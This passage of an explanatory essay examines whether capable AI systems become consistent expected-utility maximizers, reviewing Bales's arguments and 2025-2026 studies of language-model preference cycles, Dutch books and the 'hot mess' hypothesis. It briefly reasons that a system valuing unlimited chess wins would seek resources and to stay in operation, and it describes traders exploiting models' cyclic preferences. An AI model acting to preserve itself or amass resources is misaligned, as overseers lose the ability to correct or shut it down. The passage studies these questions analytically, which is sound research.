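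Choosing a starting point raises the same difficulty as choosing when the present-biased agent rewrites itself. According to the post, updateless theorists disagree about how far back an agent should go. If it goes back to before it existed, it knows nothing about the universe. If it goes back only to its creation, it could have committed itself then, except that no limited agent can think through every possible commitment at once.

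The post suggests that an agent should instead choose its policy using everything it knows now, and rewrite itself to follow that policy. This would let it use whatever mathematics it had already learned. But if it could rewrite itself as soon as it was switched on, it might make the same early mistakes, so it would be safer to let it learn first.

Demski and colleagues also recognize that a limited agent's first beliefs can be almost arbitrary. They want an updateless agent to learn from new information unless it has a good reason not to. In their example, the agent sees some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias before the real toss. If the predictor takes those tosses into account when working out what the agent would have done, the agent should use them too, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent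 might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Demski and colleagues have not yet worked out how to extend this to what an agent learns by calculation, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent changes its mind just by thinking.

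## Whether capable AI systems become consistent

An agent that can rewrite itself may still leave some of its preferences inconsistent. The best-known argument that capable AI systems will nevertheless become consistent has three steps:

- An agent that doesn't act as if it maximized expected utility is open to exploitation.
- A highly capable AI system won't be open to exploitation, so it will act as if it maximized expected utility.
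- Knowing this about a system helps us predict what it will do.

The philosopher Adam Bales argues that all three steps fail as they stand, but that a weaker version of the argument survives.

### Where the forecast breaks down

Bales objects to the first step because nobody has found a full money pump against agents that violate continuity. Suppose an AI system that promotes human wellbeing treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to reduce the chance of such suffering, however small that chance was. But a swindler couldn't easily exploit it by promising infinite good in return for £100, because the system could probably do more good with the money elsewhere. Bales suggests either keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption or using a theory without it, though a theory with fewer axioms also rules out less behavior.

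Bales uses company boards to argue against the second step. A board of three can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time, even if every member's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, so the danger of exploitation must be small or the benefits of voting must outweigh it.

Bales adds that an inconsistent system may never meet anyone able to exploit it, and that a consistent one is still vulnerable to fraud, threats and better-informed traders. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it about the stock market than by making its preferences consistent. Camara's theorems suggest that exact consistency can also require more computation than any real machine has.

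An AI that designs its own successor has a further reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the cycle might pay to give up C for A, even though the first system prefers C.

The third step fails because any behavior fits some utility function over whole histories. To predict what AI systems will do, we need to know something about which utility functions they are likely to have. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that simple functions are more likely. For example, a system that values every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many, has a reason to acquire resources and stay in operation. But this prediction depends much more on the system's goal than on the axioms.

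Bales thinks it can still be defended that efforts to make AI systems more capable will push them toward approximate consistency, mainly in the situations they meet most often and those where someone is likely to exploit them.

### Pressure from training, customers and adversaries

Grace similarly holds that the considerations in money-pump arguments push an AI toward pursuing goals, even if they don't guarantee that it will. An agent with inconsistent preferences about outcomes does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Once it does, it will pursue outcomes more steadily.

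The best reply to Bales is that AI systems face far more of this pressure than company boards do. Developers train a system on huge numbers of tasks, and habits that lose reward tend to disappear. Customers abandon products that waste their money. Adversaries can try thousands of offers on one copy of a system, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. The trading program with 1,000 decisions left had no reason to spend 50 units removing a flaw that would lose it only 10. But a million copies would together lose 10 million units, and one repair to their shared code would still cost only 50.

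There is some evidence that training makes AI systems more consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews work in which developers rewarded a model only for forecasting well, and its forecasts also became more consistent with each other. Andrews proposes penalizing contradictions directly during training. A program could compute the penalty from the model's answers without knowing which were right.

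Still, training and competition remove only the losses that actually occur. A developer could also stop a money pump with a spending limit, which would leave the system's preferences unchanged. The reply therefore supports Bales's weaker claim better than it supports the original forecast.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers don't have to aim for consistency across everything a system does. They favor tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit any single utility function. A travel assistant, for example, could rank flights and rank hotels without comparing a cheaper flight with a change in tax law. Like the gaps that Thornley wants to build in, such missing comparisons need not leave the assistant open to exploitation.

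On this view, developers should hold a system to the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. To predict its behavior, researchers should study its mechanism and the economic pressures on it. This is a good answer to the claim that capable systems must be consistent in everything. But companies may still build systems that pursue broad goals over long periods, since these may earn them more.

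### Rankings that become clearer with scale

The most influential measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models, the newest from late 2024, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted utilities to some of the answers and checked how well these utilities predicted the rest.

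The fit improved as models grew, and cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing at random in every pair would have produced cycles in about 25% of triples.

Larger models also came closer to following the expected-utility formula, in which the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, equals the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The same happened when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

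### How much depends on the question

Some models answer "A" to every close question, whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference. They average over both orders, so these answers count as 50–50, and the fitted utilities then predict the other choices better. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with seven languages, spelling mistakes, different labels and long stretches of unrelated code, and found that the utilities changed little.

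But averaging can also make a model appear to have a ranking when it has none. The table shows how often an imaginary model rates one act worse than another in two sets of questions.

| Judgment | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The second set contains the opposite cycle. Yet the averages rank A as the worst act, then B, then C.

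In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something like this in real models. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. Each model saw 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders.

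In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer to every pair. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to give each of those answers a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

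When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, it didn't match the model's ranking in any single set. This is only an indirect criticism of Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged over two orders of the same question, not over different stories. But an agent at work usually sees its options in only one order, and a trader who knows which position the agent favors can choose that order.

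Sensitivity to presentation also appears in economic choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. When the two portfolios were identical, most models still strongly favored one position. After correcting for this, they found few cycles in the models' preferences, with transitivity scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for several others. The models also never ranked a portfolio above one with a higher return and lower risk.

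Adding a clearly worse third portfolio, however, changed the odds between the first two. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that different prompts can greatly change a model's revealed preferences in hotel bookings. That may be sensible if the prompt describes the customer, but an option's position on a list is not evidence of its value.

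### Noise and stable contradictions

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may contradict itself by chance. It may also give the same contradictory answers every time. Asking the same questions again can distinguish the two.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this for beliefs, with 15 models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. At those prices, a bookmaker who bought a ticket paying $1 on each range and sold one on the combined range would make a sure profit of 3.34 cents.

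On average, the best possible Dutch book took about 0.2% of the total stake from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, and about 20% from Mistral Small 3.2, with the other models in between. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. But consistency on this test didn't simply grow with capability, since GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

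Random variation doesn't explain most of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions. The contradictions nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a stock at once. This resembles choice bracketing, since the model could make its answers fit together when it saw all the questions but not when it saw them one at a time. Irrelevant remarks increased the contradictions. A user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" had a large effect, and even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had some effect.

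The "hot mess" hypothesis, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, centers on random variation. It holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. Sohl-Dickstein's first evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. These rankings are weak evidence, since people may notice more contradictions in things that do more.

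Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea with experiments. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. They then split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

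Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Model size had a less clear effect, as larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose with size. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

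Error-incoherence can rise while a system becomes more reliable. Suppose an old machine cuts planks 2 mm too long on average, with a variance of 4 mm², and a new one cuts them 1 mm too long, with a variance of 3 mm².

| Machine | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| New | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The new machine is more accurate and varies less, but variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error. The measure also doesn't show whether a system satisfies the four axioms. An agent that makes the Allais choices every time violates them with no variance, and an expected-utility maximizer that makes random errors in carrying out its choices has high variance. The hot mess results therefore count against the idea that capable models steadily pursue a single goal over long tasks, but they don't contradict the finding that cycles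 become rarer.

### Risk and delay

Wasson and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, recorded answers that models gave without reasoning first, which may make current systems look less consistent than they are. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms, including independence, and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering.

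With reasoning switched on, a small Qwen3 model chose between sure sums and gambles almost entirely by average payoff, and it weighted probabilities at close to their stated values. An agent that chooses this way doesn't make the Allais choices. The model preferred known odds to unknown ones, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn, though it may just have assumed the unknown odds were unfavorable. When the prompt told it to feel fear, it refused nearly every gamble.

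The evidence on time consistency suggests the opposite. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after one to 60 months. As models grew, exponential discounting fitted their answers less well, and hyperbolic discounting fitted better, as it does for people. Hyperbolic discounting is one of the patterns that lead an agent to reverse its plans.

As models grow, they may therefore become both more transitive and less dynamically consistent. But Mazeika and colleagues asked models only about choices seen from the present, and never checked whether those choices changed when the later date arrived. They also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve.

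### From questionnaires to work

A model can give consistent answers to a questionnaire without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told them that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

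Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models doing the writing could have done better, because pieces written after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of their comparisons. They also wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so the outcome had some effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent answers are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere. But their experiment measured only the quality of writing, and a preference might still affect which action an agent takes.

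In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested choices closer to those models make at work by having 20 models start or complete whichever task they picked. The models chose between longer and shorter versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between professional assignments. Cyclic preferences again became rarer as capability increased. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' main finding with choices that had consequences for the model, if only small ones. But each choice was separate, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would keep to a plan or stop a trader from leading it through a cycle of trades.

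A money pump would test this directly. According to Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues found in 2025 that traders could exploit language models' cyclic preferences this way. No one seems to have published a money-pump experiment on the models of 2026, or on agents that manage real money over many trades.
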